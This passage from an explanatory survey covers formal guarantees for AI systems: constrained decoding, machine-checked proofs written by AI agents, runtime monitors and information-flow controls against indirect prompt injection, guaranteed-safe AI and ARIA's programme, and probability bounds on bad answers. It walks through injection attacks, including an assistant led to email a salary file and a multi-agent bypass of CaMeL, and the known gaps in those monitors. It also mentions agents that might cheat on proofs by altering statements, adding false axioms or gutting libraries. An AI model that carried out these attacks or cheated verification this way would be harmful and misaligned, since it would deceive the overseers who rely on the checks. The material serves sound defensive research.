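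A plan that obeys every rule may still fail at its task. Picking up block A and putting it down again is valid, but it doesn't put A on top of B. SEM-CTRL therefore adds a tree search that explores only valid plans and scores each complete plan by how well it does the task. With SEM-CTRL, models of about one billion parameters outperformed much larger reasoning models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Much of that success must come from the rules and the scoring, which somebody has to write for each new kind of task. Writing them is easy for Blocksworld but much harder for a customer's refund request.

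### When the mask rejects valid programs

Biagiola and colleagues tested whether type constraints lead to better programs. They used Mündler and colleagues' TypeScript decoder with the same six models, and ran each model ten times at three temperatures on the 159 short programming problems of HumanEval. They also ran the weakest and strongest models on the 390 problems of MBPP, a similar set. A program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, and as a failure if the model needed more than 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds.

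These are the percentages for HumanEval at the lowest temperature:

| Model | Correct, constrained | Correct, unconstrained | Compiles, constrained | Compiles, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 32.0 | 35.7 | 90.7 | 91.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 50.5 | 58.4 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 67.6 | 70.4 | 94.6 | 98.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 72.3 | 82.3 | 90.9 | 98.1 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.0 | 74.8 | 95.6 | 98.3 |
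| CodeLlama 34B | 46.5 | 50.3 | 94.9 | 92.6 |

Unconstrained decoding scored higher on correctness in every case, including on MBPP, although the difference was not significant for two models on HumanEval at the highest temperature. Four of the six models in the table also produced programs that compiled less often with the constraint, which is more surprising because the constraint was meant to make them compile.

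This happens because the decoder rejects valid programs. It doesn't support imports, user-defined types, or calls to functions defined later in the file, all of which models use often. Of 4,231 programs that Gemma-2 2B wrote without constraints and that compiled, the decoder's type checker would have rejected 982 (23%).

In one problem, the task was to count even and odd palindromes. Without the constraint, a model called a function `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows. Under the constraint, the model wrote "is" but could not continue with "Palindrome", because it had not yet defined that function. It wrote `isNaN` instead, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The program compiled and had the right types, but it didn't check for palindromes. In other runs, the model got stuck after the same wrong turn and repeated itself until it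 reached the limit.

This damage is separate from the distortion that even a perfect mask causes by favouring unlikely continuations. Qwen-2.5 32B's accuracy fell by ten points, but it ran out of tokens or time in only 3.5% of cases, so type-checker crashes and well-typed wrong answers like the `isNaN` program must explain much of the loss.

Biagiola and colleagues tried two remedies. (The "alignment" in their title means the fit between the model, the constraint and the programming language, not alignment with human values.) The first remedy trained the model by reinforcement learning to write programs that the decoder accepts. This raised Qwen's constrained score on HumanEval from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% that the retrained model scored without constraints. Gemma-2 2B's constrained and unconstrained scores tied after training, but mainly because the unconstrained score fell.

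The other remedy was a complete constraint, which they tested on TOML, a simple format for configuration files. With a grammar that accepts all valid TOML syntax, Gemma-2 2B's exactly correct answers rose from 31.3% to 48.1%, and Qwen-2.5 32B gained one point. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer model with 80 billion parameters, scored 62.5% with or without the grammar, since it hardly ever made syntax errors. When they changed the grammar to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell to 1.9%. The changed grammar could still express the same content, but the model habitually writes that space, and without it nearly every answer ran on until it hit a limit.

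The TOML result concerns syntax, so it doesn't show that a complete type constraint would help in the same way. Biagiola and colleagues themselves advise designers to put soundness first, because an unsound constraint guarantees nothing. ChopChop avoids the choice between soundness and completeness because its final check provides the guarantee, so the mask only has to guide generation.

An alternative to masking is to let the model write freely and have the software discard any program the compiler rejects. Every remaining program is then well typed. At a compilation rate of 98%, this discards one program in fifty. Current models are stronger than most of those in the table, so masking probably helps them even less in ordinary programming languages.

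### A proof that the kernel accepts

Checking afterwards also allows much richer properties than types, if the model supplies a proof with its program. The usual tools are *proof assistants* such as Lean and Rocq. In these languages, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof is a value of that type. For example, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the *kernel* can therefore check proofs by a kind of type checking.

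Suppose the online shop's assistant writes a function that works out refunds. In Lean, the function and a theorem about it could look like this:

```
def refund (paid requested : Nat) : Nat :=
  if requested ≤ paid then requested else paid

theorem refund_le_paid (paid requested : Nat) :
    refund paid requested ≤ paid := by
  unfold refund
  split <;> omega
```

The theorem states that a refund never exceeds the amount paid, for all whole numbers `paid` and `requested`, whereas a test would check only one pair of amounts. The last two lines are the proof. They replace `refund` with its definition, split the problem into the two branches of the "if", and prove each branch with a procedure for simple arithmetic. Lean expands these commands into a complete proof, which the kernel checks.

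The kernel rejects any wrong step, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the last two lines. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) applies the same idea to the intermediate parts of a large proof, such as the conditions that hold each time a loop repeats. Lean checks all of these parts, so AI agents can write them even if we don't trust the agents.

A model could still cheat by changing the statement or by adding a false axiom, from which anything follows. The acceptance step must therefore check the proof against a statement that people have approved. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a tool named comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. Keles also reports that people discussing such proofs now consider that a language model may have exploited a bug in the kernel.

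### The trusted base of verified software

Besides the kernel, the trusted base contains everything that connects the theorem to a running machine. For the cryptographic code in *Scaling Verification*, this includes the Rust compiler, the processor, and the Lean version of each published standard. The proofs establish only that the code computes the right results. The programmers also wrote it so that its running time would not reveal secret keys, but the theorems don't cover this.

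One way to shrink the trusted base is to prove theorems about the *binary*, the machine instructions that the compiler produces. The proof then holds even if the compiler has a bug. The same model of the processor also works for every programming language. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents such a proof for a program on x86, the kind of processor in most servers and desktop computers. Leip notes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V, a simpler and less common design.

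*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) shows how much work verification can take. The researchers used AI agents to help verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel for RISC-V. The code has 6,657 lines and the proof about 1.6 million, or some 240 for each line of code. The researchers designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate layers, and their instructions to the agents totalled three times the length of the paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor, which was part of the trusted base.

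Such errors can undermine a verified program even when its own theorem is right. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The blogger ran it on many generated inputs and found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, and the theorem about zlib did not cover it.

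### From fuzz tests to theorems

Until recently, proofs took too much work to write for most software. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines that took two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a process that takes much less work. The company developed it with Theorem, a formal-methods firm, and applied it to 123 open-source libraries in October 2026.

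The specification comes from existing tests. Many open-source projects take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme for *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. For this purpose each project keeps a *fuzz harness*, a short program that passes the input to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, set out how the process turns a harness into a theorem:

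1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one RISC-V binary. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes, so that no error passes silently.
2. Software combines the binary with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the specification from them. Nobody writes any part of it by hand.
3. An agent running Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
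4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library, the software generates a new specification for the patched binary, and the agent proves that instead.

The theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without memory errors or failed assertions, whatever the modelled operating system does. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all. The agent also found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

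In step 4, the agent could cheat by rewriting the library to do nothing, so that it never crashes. To discourage this, the process penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs all patches for auditing. Where a patch was necessary, the theorem holds for the patched library, not the version already in use. The theorem also applies to a single-threaded RISC-V build, while most servers run multithreaded x86 builds.

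The agents proved theorems for 239 entry points in total. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and Keles, who puts the total at a billion lines, disagree about the length of the proofs. Lim and colleagues say a typical proof has about 600,000 lines, which would make roughly 143 million lines for 239 proofs, so the lower figure is more plausible. People can check the proofs without reading them, but they need copies to run the checker, and Lim and colleagues found public proofs for only 32 of the libraries.

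### Signal's encryption

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved deeper properties, concerning the security of libsignal, the library that implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. The proofs apply to the library's machine code for AArch64, the type of processor in nearly all phones. An agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance, and a team of other agents then wrote the proofs without human help.

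One of the properties is *forward secrecy*, which means someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is *post-compromise security*, which means a conversation becomes secret again after a theft, once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys. Chaudhuri and colleagues also proved authentication and the secrecy of the opening exchange. These are the first proofs to connect such security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

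The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, though the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million". The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics whose correctness the proof checker cannot confirm. A mistake in any of these lines could change what the theorems mean. There is one such line for every 250 lines of proof, but together they are still about three times as long as seL4.

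EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the theorems cover only a test binary for conversations between two people, not the whole of libsignal. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* notes that the proofs leave out group chats, the phone apps themselves, key generation, and attacks that exploit side effects such as timing.

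Anthropic and Theorem needed almost no work to write their specification, because "the program never crashes" means the same thing for every library. But a compression library that never crashes may still corrupt files, unless its harness checks for that. The other project's specification, "nobody else can read the messages", is much closer to what users want, but it took thousands of lines to define.

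### A statement that was already precise

Mathematics has an advantage here, because mathematicians often agree on the exact statement long before anyone can prove it. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function ζ, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and it fits on one line:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed both this proof and a later, 76,000-line version by computer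 (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Readers can rely on such a proof without reading it if they know that the theorem at the end is the Riemann hypothesis, that its definitions of the complex numbers and the zeta function are the usual ones, that the proof uses no extra axioms, and that the checker works.

There is almost no specification gap in this case, because the formal statement is what mathematicians wanted to know. Software projects seldom start with a comparable statement.

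### A verified program that is still wrong

In response to Anthropic and Theorem's work, Lim and colleagues argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part may be deciding what to prove. Their example is a small library for reading data in pieces, with functions to open a stream, read from it and close it. A program may call the read function repeatedly, and the library keeps track of the current position.

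If a program requests more data than is left in a stream, the read function should return only what is left. Because of a bug, it checks the request against the stream's total length instead. Suppose the stream is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice. After the first read, 24 bytes are left. The second request is still less than 64, so the function copies 40 bytes, reading 16 bytes past the end of the data. Those 16 bytes could contain anything, including a password.

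The fuzz harness for this library opens a stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read, the amount left equals the total length, so the comparison is correct and the program never crashes. A proof that the program never crashes would be valid for every input up to 64 MB, but the library would still contain the bug.

Lim and colleagues made up this library, but real harnesses have the same weakness. Across 29 of the verified libraries, the harness uses an average of only 22.1% of the library's functions. For cJSON, a popular library for reading JSON, the harness uses 6.5%. Even a harness that uses every function may call them in only one order.

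They propose *verification harnesses* instead. These interpret the input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40 bytes, read 40 bytes, close", and skip any that break the library's rules, like reading from a closed stream. A proof that a harness never crashes would cover every order of calls that the rules allow. AI agents wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries. The harnesses use 89.3% of the functions on average, and ordinary fuzzing with them has already found new bugs.

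But nobody has yet proved the resulting theorems. A prover can follow a fixed sequence of calls step by step, but to cover sequences of any length it needs an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every call. In the small library, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the length of the stream. Real libraries need far more complicated ones. Proof has therefore stopped being the hard part only for the specifications that people have tried so far, and better specifications may make it the hard part again.

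Leaving the specification to the model is not reliable either. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect evidence that models often get specifications wrong, though both work for a company that sells verification. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the underlying algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In another study, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements, but only 60.5% meant the same as the originals.

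The errors can be very small. Tolmach and Klaus repeat an example in which the input deliberately stated that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. A model translated this into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

A weak specification causes the opposite problem, because bad programs can satisfy it too. The refund theorem above also holds for a function that never refunds anything. To rule this out, somebody has to notice that a second theorem is missing, which would say that the function returns the requested amount whenever the customer paid at least that much.

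For now, that means people have to read the specifications, and they can read only so much. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that secure internet connections, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and nobody could properly review a harness that large.

Keles suggests replacing the phrase "formally verified software" with a statement of the property verified, the program it applies to, and the assumptions behind the proof. Correctness has a fairly clear definition for a database, but for a user interface it depends on taste and on what users ask for. One can prove specific properties of an interface, such as that a button always responds, but Keles considers verifying the whole interface hopeless.

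## Enforced limits on an agent's actions

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools. It requests an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, reads the result and then requests the next one. Because it chooses its actions as it runs, a proof about a finished program doesn't cover it. Nobody can prove much about which actions it will request. But the model only produces text, and ordinary software carries out the requests. That software can check each request against a formal policy and refuse any that violate it, even if an attacker controls what the model writes.

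Most of these systems are meant to stop *indirect prompt injection*. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the agent follows them when it reads the text.

### A confidential file and an outside address

Suppose the online shop gives its employees an email assistant that must never send a confidential file outside the company. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write such policies in Datalog, a simple logical language first developed for querying databases. A version of their example needs three rules:

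```
secret(E) :- confidential_file(E).
secret(E) :- depends_on(E, D), secret(D).
deny(A)   :- external_email(A), secret(A).
```

The letters stand for events, such as the arrival of a file's contents or a request to send an email. The first rule labels an event secret if it delivers a confidential file. The second labels an event secret if it may depend on a secret event. The third blocks any secret request to email an outsider.

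An employee asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's document, in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The assistant obeys the attacker:

1. It reads the supplier's document (event 1) and then the salary file (event 2), which the company has labelled confidential.
2. It requests an email to the outside address (event 3). The monitor, the program that checks requests, holds the email back.
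3. The monitor collects the facts: confidential_file(2), external_email(3), depends_on(3, 1) and depends_on(3, 2).
4. It applies the rules. Event 2 is secret, so event 3 is secret too, and deny(3) follows.
5. The software discards the email and tells the assistant why. The assistant can still give the employee the summary.

Evaluating a Datalog policy on a finite set of facts always produces a decision, and the same facts always produce the same decision. The argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds for any model and any prompt. It does depend on every email passing through the monitor, the company having labelled its files correctly, and the monitor recording every dependency. Palumbo and colleagues therefore count the monitor and the recording software as part of the trusted base.

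Their own policy blocks an email only if untrusted text also influenced it. An employee could then have the assistant send a confidential file to the company's auditors, which the stricter rules above forbid.

### Following the data

An attacker could try to get around a rule about one file by having the agent copy it first. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then uploads the file again. The monitor should allow the first upload and refuse the second, though the two commands are identical.

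Tether keeps a sensitivity label for every file and passes it on to every copy. Because even a short script may open files and contact servers in ways that are hard to predict from reading it, Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back any network traffic, and records what the command does. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether applies the changes. Otherwise it discards them.

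Tether can't track how a script uses the data it reads. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a flow of data from the first to the second. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing real leaks.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, so users can prove properties of a policy, such as that it never allows network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope leaves out attacks through databases and background programs, whose data Tether can't follow in detail, although it can block access to them altogether. It also leaves out attacks that break no data-flow rule, which might include a deliberate bug in the code the agent was asked to write.

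Policies can also cover the order of actions. *Sapien* (2026) allows a tool call only if it and the calls before it form the beginning of a permitted sequence. This is constrained decoding applied to tool calls instead of tokens. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written rules into checks that take microseconds. These checks use only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so the model can't get an action approved by claiming that the customer has already confirmed it.

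*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested formal rules on recorded agent runs and found that the rules' value depended as much on what the records contained as on what the rule language could express. For example, a rule about where an email address came from can't work if the log doesn't show its origin.

### Contracts around model calls

A *contract* places conditions on a single call to the model. The programmer writes a pre-condition that the input must meet and a post-condition that the output must meet. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a system in which an output that fails its check goes back to the model with the error message, and the model tries again. If each attempt passed with probability 0.8, independently of the others, at least one of three attempts would pass with probability 1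 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

Whether there is a guarantee depends on what the software does after the last failure. Leoveanu-Condrei's software can return either a safe default or the model's raw output, and the contract guarantees nothing if it returns the raw output. For the email assistant, the safe default is to send nothing.

### Separating instructions from data

The monitors described so far let an injected instruction reach the model and then block its effects. Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this "dual LLM" pattern in 2023. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built on it in Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025.

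*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the team's messages and tell him the meeting is at three.

1. A *privileged* model sees the request but none of the messages. It writes a short program: read the messages, extract Bob's address, send the text to that address.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the messages in a variable, which the privileged model never reads.
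3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, extracts the address from the messages.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, it checks these tags against a policy.

An attacker who hides instructions in the messages can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without access to the messages. This property is called *control-flow integrity*. The attacker can still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The policy might guard against this by allowing emails only to addresses from a trusted source, but then the interpreter also blocks emails to the real Bob, since his address came from the same untrusted messages.

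If the whole program is available in advance, it can be checked against rules that a monitor can't enforce just by stopping actions. "Resolve or escalate every incident ticket you open" is such a rule, because it isn't a safety property. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, translates the program into a finite-state machine and checks every path through it before any tool runs. It caught all seven unsafe plans in a test designed around such rules, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. It could check only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for the AgentDojo benchmark this way, because others depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can read a shared file.

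Microsoft's FIDES, from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, allows the agent to plan as it goes. Each piece of data has a set of permitted readers, and anything derived from two pieces has only the readers they share:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The assistant may send an email only if every recipient may read its contents. For example, if only employees may read the salary file, the assistant can't send an outsider an email that draws on it.

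Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted data in variables, but its planning model may open a variable when necessary. From then on, everything the model does counts as influenced by untrusted data, and the policy forbids most actions with consequences. A quarantined model can also answer a yes-or-no question about the data, and constrained decoding ensures that it returns nothing else. An attacker can then influence only one bit, which a policy may accept.

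Costa and colleagues prove *explicit secrecy*, which means that secret data never flows directly to a place where an outsider can read it. The data may still leak through the agent's choices. If the agent emails a supplier only when a confidential file shows that the contract will be renewed, the supplier learns something from the email's arrival, whatever it contains. Preventing such leaks would essentially mean banning any action with public effects once the agent had read something secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

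The guarantee may also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three CaMeL agents: one to coordinate, one to read a database of job applicants and one to send notifications. The coordinator put a summary of the database into its instructions to the notification agent, so an attack hidden in the database became part of a trusted request. The notification agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent's own guarantee still held.

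The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels, and to reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On 949 attacks, the average success rate over five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the two channels. The argument for the design is sound, but CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies, so the current software may not fully enforce the design.

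### What the restrictions cost

Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four settings, along with injection attacks. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-4o, an older model, completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Setting | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
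| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero. Many of the banking failures were intentional and will remain even with better models, because the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy is designed to prevent.

Enforced limits can reduce an agent's success at its tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data.

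The security benefit can look small on the same kind of test. In *SPA* (2026), information-flow checks reduced successful attacks from 4 in 949 to none, while the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. But these tests used fixed attacks. In a large public competition, people who adapted their attacks to the target succeeded against every frontier model included.

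Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to the usual comparison for a different reason. In practice, an agent without a guarantee has to ask a person for approval before it does anything with consequences. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that o3-mini could finish without any approvals. By this measure, the checks make an agent more useful. The plain agent finished 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, 59.1%. PRUDENTIA tells the model what the policies are so that it can plan around them.

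When approval is needed, PRUDENTIA can prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of a single action. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. The guarantee then depends on the user noticing a malicious email, and people who see many approval requests tend to approve them without reading.

Simple checks can even improve an agent's work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that they raised the task completion rate on one benchmark by blocking forbidden database changes that would have made the task impossible to finish.

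The rules block more actions over a long session, because labels spread. Once the email assistant has read the salary file, every later email may depend on it, so the rules above block all further emails to outsiders. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" in groups of agents. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them slowed the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. Somebody therefore has to decide when to lower a label, and the guarantee then depends partly on that decision.

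The specification gap also remains. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a checker that always gives the same answer for the same input may still be wrong.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of guarantee to an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
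- A specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, either with certainty or up to a stated probability.

A "gatekeeper" can then allow only actions that come with such a proof. Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a 100-litre tank. In the world model, the tank gains at most 2 litres a minute when the valve is open and nothing when it is shut. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The gatekeeper measures the level every minute and keeps the valve shut for the next minute if the level is above 90 litres.

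If the tank starts with 92 litres or less, it never holds more than 92, whatever the AI system requests. This is because the level can't rise when it is above 90 litres, and from 90 or below it rises by at most 2 before the next check. But the tank may still overflow if the water pressure surges, the sensor sticks or someone adds water with a hose.

Critics argue that nobody has a world model this reliable for the things that matter most. There are no equations for how a market will react to a trade, or how a person will react to a persuasive message. A capable AI system that searches for actions the verifier will accept may find ones whose effects the world model predicts wrongly. There is also no formal definition of harm. A list of forbidden outcomes will omit some harms, and a rule broad enough to cover them all would forbid almost everything. Some of these critics work on formal verification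 themselves and would use it to secure software and infrastructure, as one layer of defence among several.

Proponents reply that a useful guarantee doesn't need a model of the whole world. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for ARIA's programme of the same name, describes several ways to limit the problem. The model can cover a single system, such as a power grid, and can include uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. The specification can limit how likely a particular harmful outcome is, compared with doing nothing. While the system runs, a monitor can compare what happens with what the model allows, and a simpler backup controller can take over if something goes wrong.

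This is a good answer for the tank. If the level rose with the valve shut, that would reveal the error in time to open a drain. It probably also works for many engineered systems, whose operators already have equations and agreed limits. It is much weaker for persuasion or politics, where nobody knows what to measure and the damage may be done before the monitor detects anything.

### ARIA's change of plan

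ARIA's original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

Ammann, the programme's director, explains two changes in the revised plan of May 2026. AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled the programme's machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models to tools for formal modelling and proof. ARIA also now thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. Its first priority is cybersecurity, where it wants verified software of the kind AI agents have begun to produce. Energy, transport and medical devices may follow as the tools mature.

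The new plan depends less on governments agreeing to restrict AI, but it no longer relies on a gatekeeper around the most powerful systems. As AI produces more of the proofs, Ammann expects the trusted base to consist increasingly of specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check. ARIA is therefore also funding tools for reviewing specifications, and research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable. The programme runs until the end of 2027. One question it leaves open is whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, which affects how much of the work people can safely give them.

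## Bounds on the probability of a bad answer to a given prompt

Limits on an agent's actions don't cover what the model writes to a customer. For a fixed prompt and decoding procedure, the risk is the total probability of all bad answers. Nobody can list every possible answer, but one can bound this probability by sampling answers and counting the bad ones, or by reading probabilities out of the model and adding them up.

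### Counting bad answers in a sample

The online shop's 3,000 clean answers, which bounded the rate of toxic ones at 0.1%, illustrate a general rule. For n independent answers with no bad ones, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which such a clean sample would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. To certify a rate of at most one in a million, the shop needs about three million clean answers.

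Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a method in 1934 that also works when some answers are bad. The upper bound is the rate at which a sample would contain the observed number of bad answers or fewer only 5% of the time. The lower bound is the rate at which it would contain that number or more only 5% of the time. With one toxic answer in 3,000, the upper bound is 0.16% and the lower bound is 0.0017%. If both bounds must hold together with 95% confidence, each is allowed only a 2.5% chance of error, which raises the upper bound for a sample of n answers with no bad ones from 3/n to 3.7/n.

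Large samples take a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of robustness to altered prompts, with a million samples for each of 50 prompts. The full set of tests took about two weeks on eight GPUs. Each certificate had 99% confidence, but that doesn't give 99% confidence in all 50 together. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. To be 95% sure of 50 clean prompts at once, one can allow each a 0.1% chance of error, which raises the bound for each prompt from 3/n to 6.9/n.

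A sample with no bad answers also gives a lower bound of zero on their probability, so it can't show that a bad answer is possible, but the model's own probabilities can.

### Adding up probabilities with BEAVER

BEAVER, the verifier that Suresh and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, explores a tree of possible texts. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds a token. One run of the model, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every token that could follow a given text. The tips of the explored tree form the *frontier*. Each tip is a good answer, a bad answer or an unresolved text.

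Suppose a customer asks whether a parcel has left. The model starts with "Yes" (probability 0.6), "No" (0.3) or an insult (0.1). After "Yes", it stops (0.5), writes a comma (0.4) or writes an insult (0.1).

| Step | Good answers | Bad answers | Unresolved | Bounds on a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Expand the root | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 to 0.90 |
| Expand "Yes" | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 to 0.84 |

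The complete answer "Yes" has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The insults have a total probability of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16. The probability of a good answer is therefore between 0.30 and 0.84, and the probability of a bad one is at least 0.16, no matter how the unresolved texts continue.

These bounds hold after every step, so the user can stop at any time. Expanding a text divides its probability among its continuations, so the frontier's total stays at 1. Every good answer is either already in the "good" column or continues an unresolved text. The lower bound rises only when BEAVER finds a good answer, and the upper bound falls only when it finds a bad one.

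The example rejects an insult as soon as it appears, which is valid only for safety properties. By default, BEAVER checks complete answers, so it also works for other properties. Early rejection can change the verdict reached within a given compute budget. In Suresh and colleagues' own example, a model is asked for a command to list files, and any command that deletes files or changes their permissions counts as bad. After eight forward passes, the upper bound on the probability of a good answer was 0.91. Early rejection lowered it to 0.83 with three fewer passes.

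BEAVER always processes the most probable unresolved text next. Suresh and colleagues prove that this order takes the least computation to resolve every text with a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. A text is never more probable than its own beginning, so any verifier must expand every unfinished text above ε, and BEAVER expands only those. A response can begin with only one text of a given length, so the probabilities of all texts of that length sum to at most 1, and fewer than 1/ε of them can be above ε. With at most 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, BEAVER needs at most 32,000 forward passes.

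The tolerance doesn't limit the gap between the bounds, though. In the file-listing example, each unresolved text had a probability below 0.08, but their total probability was 0.33.

### What BEAVER certified

The revised evaluation covers five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of bad answer: leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. For each kind, Suresh and colleagues made 300 prompts by putting requests into manipulative contexts. They called a prompt risky if the upper bound on the probability of a good answer was below 90%, and safe if the lower bound was at least 90%.

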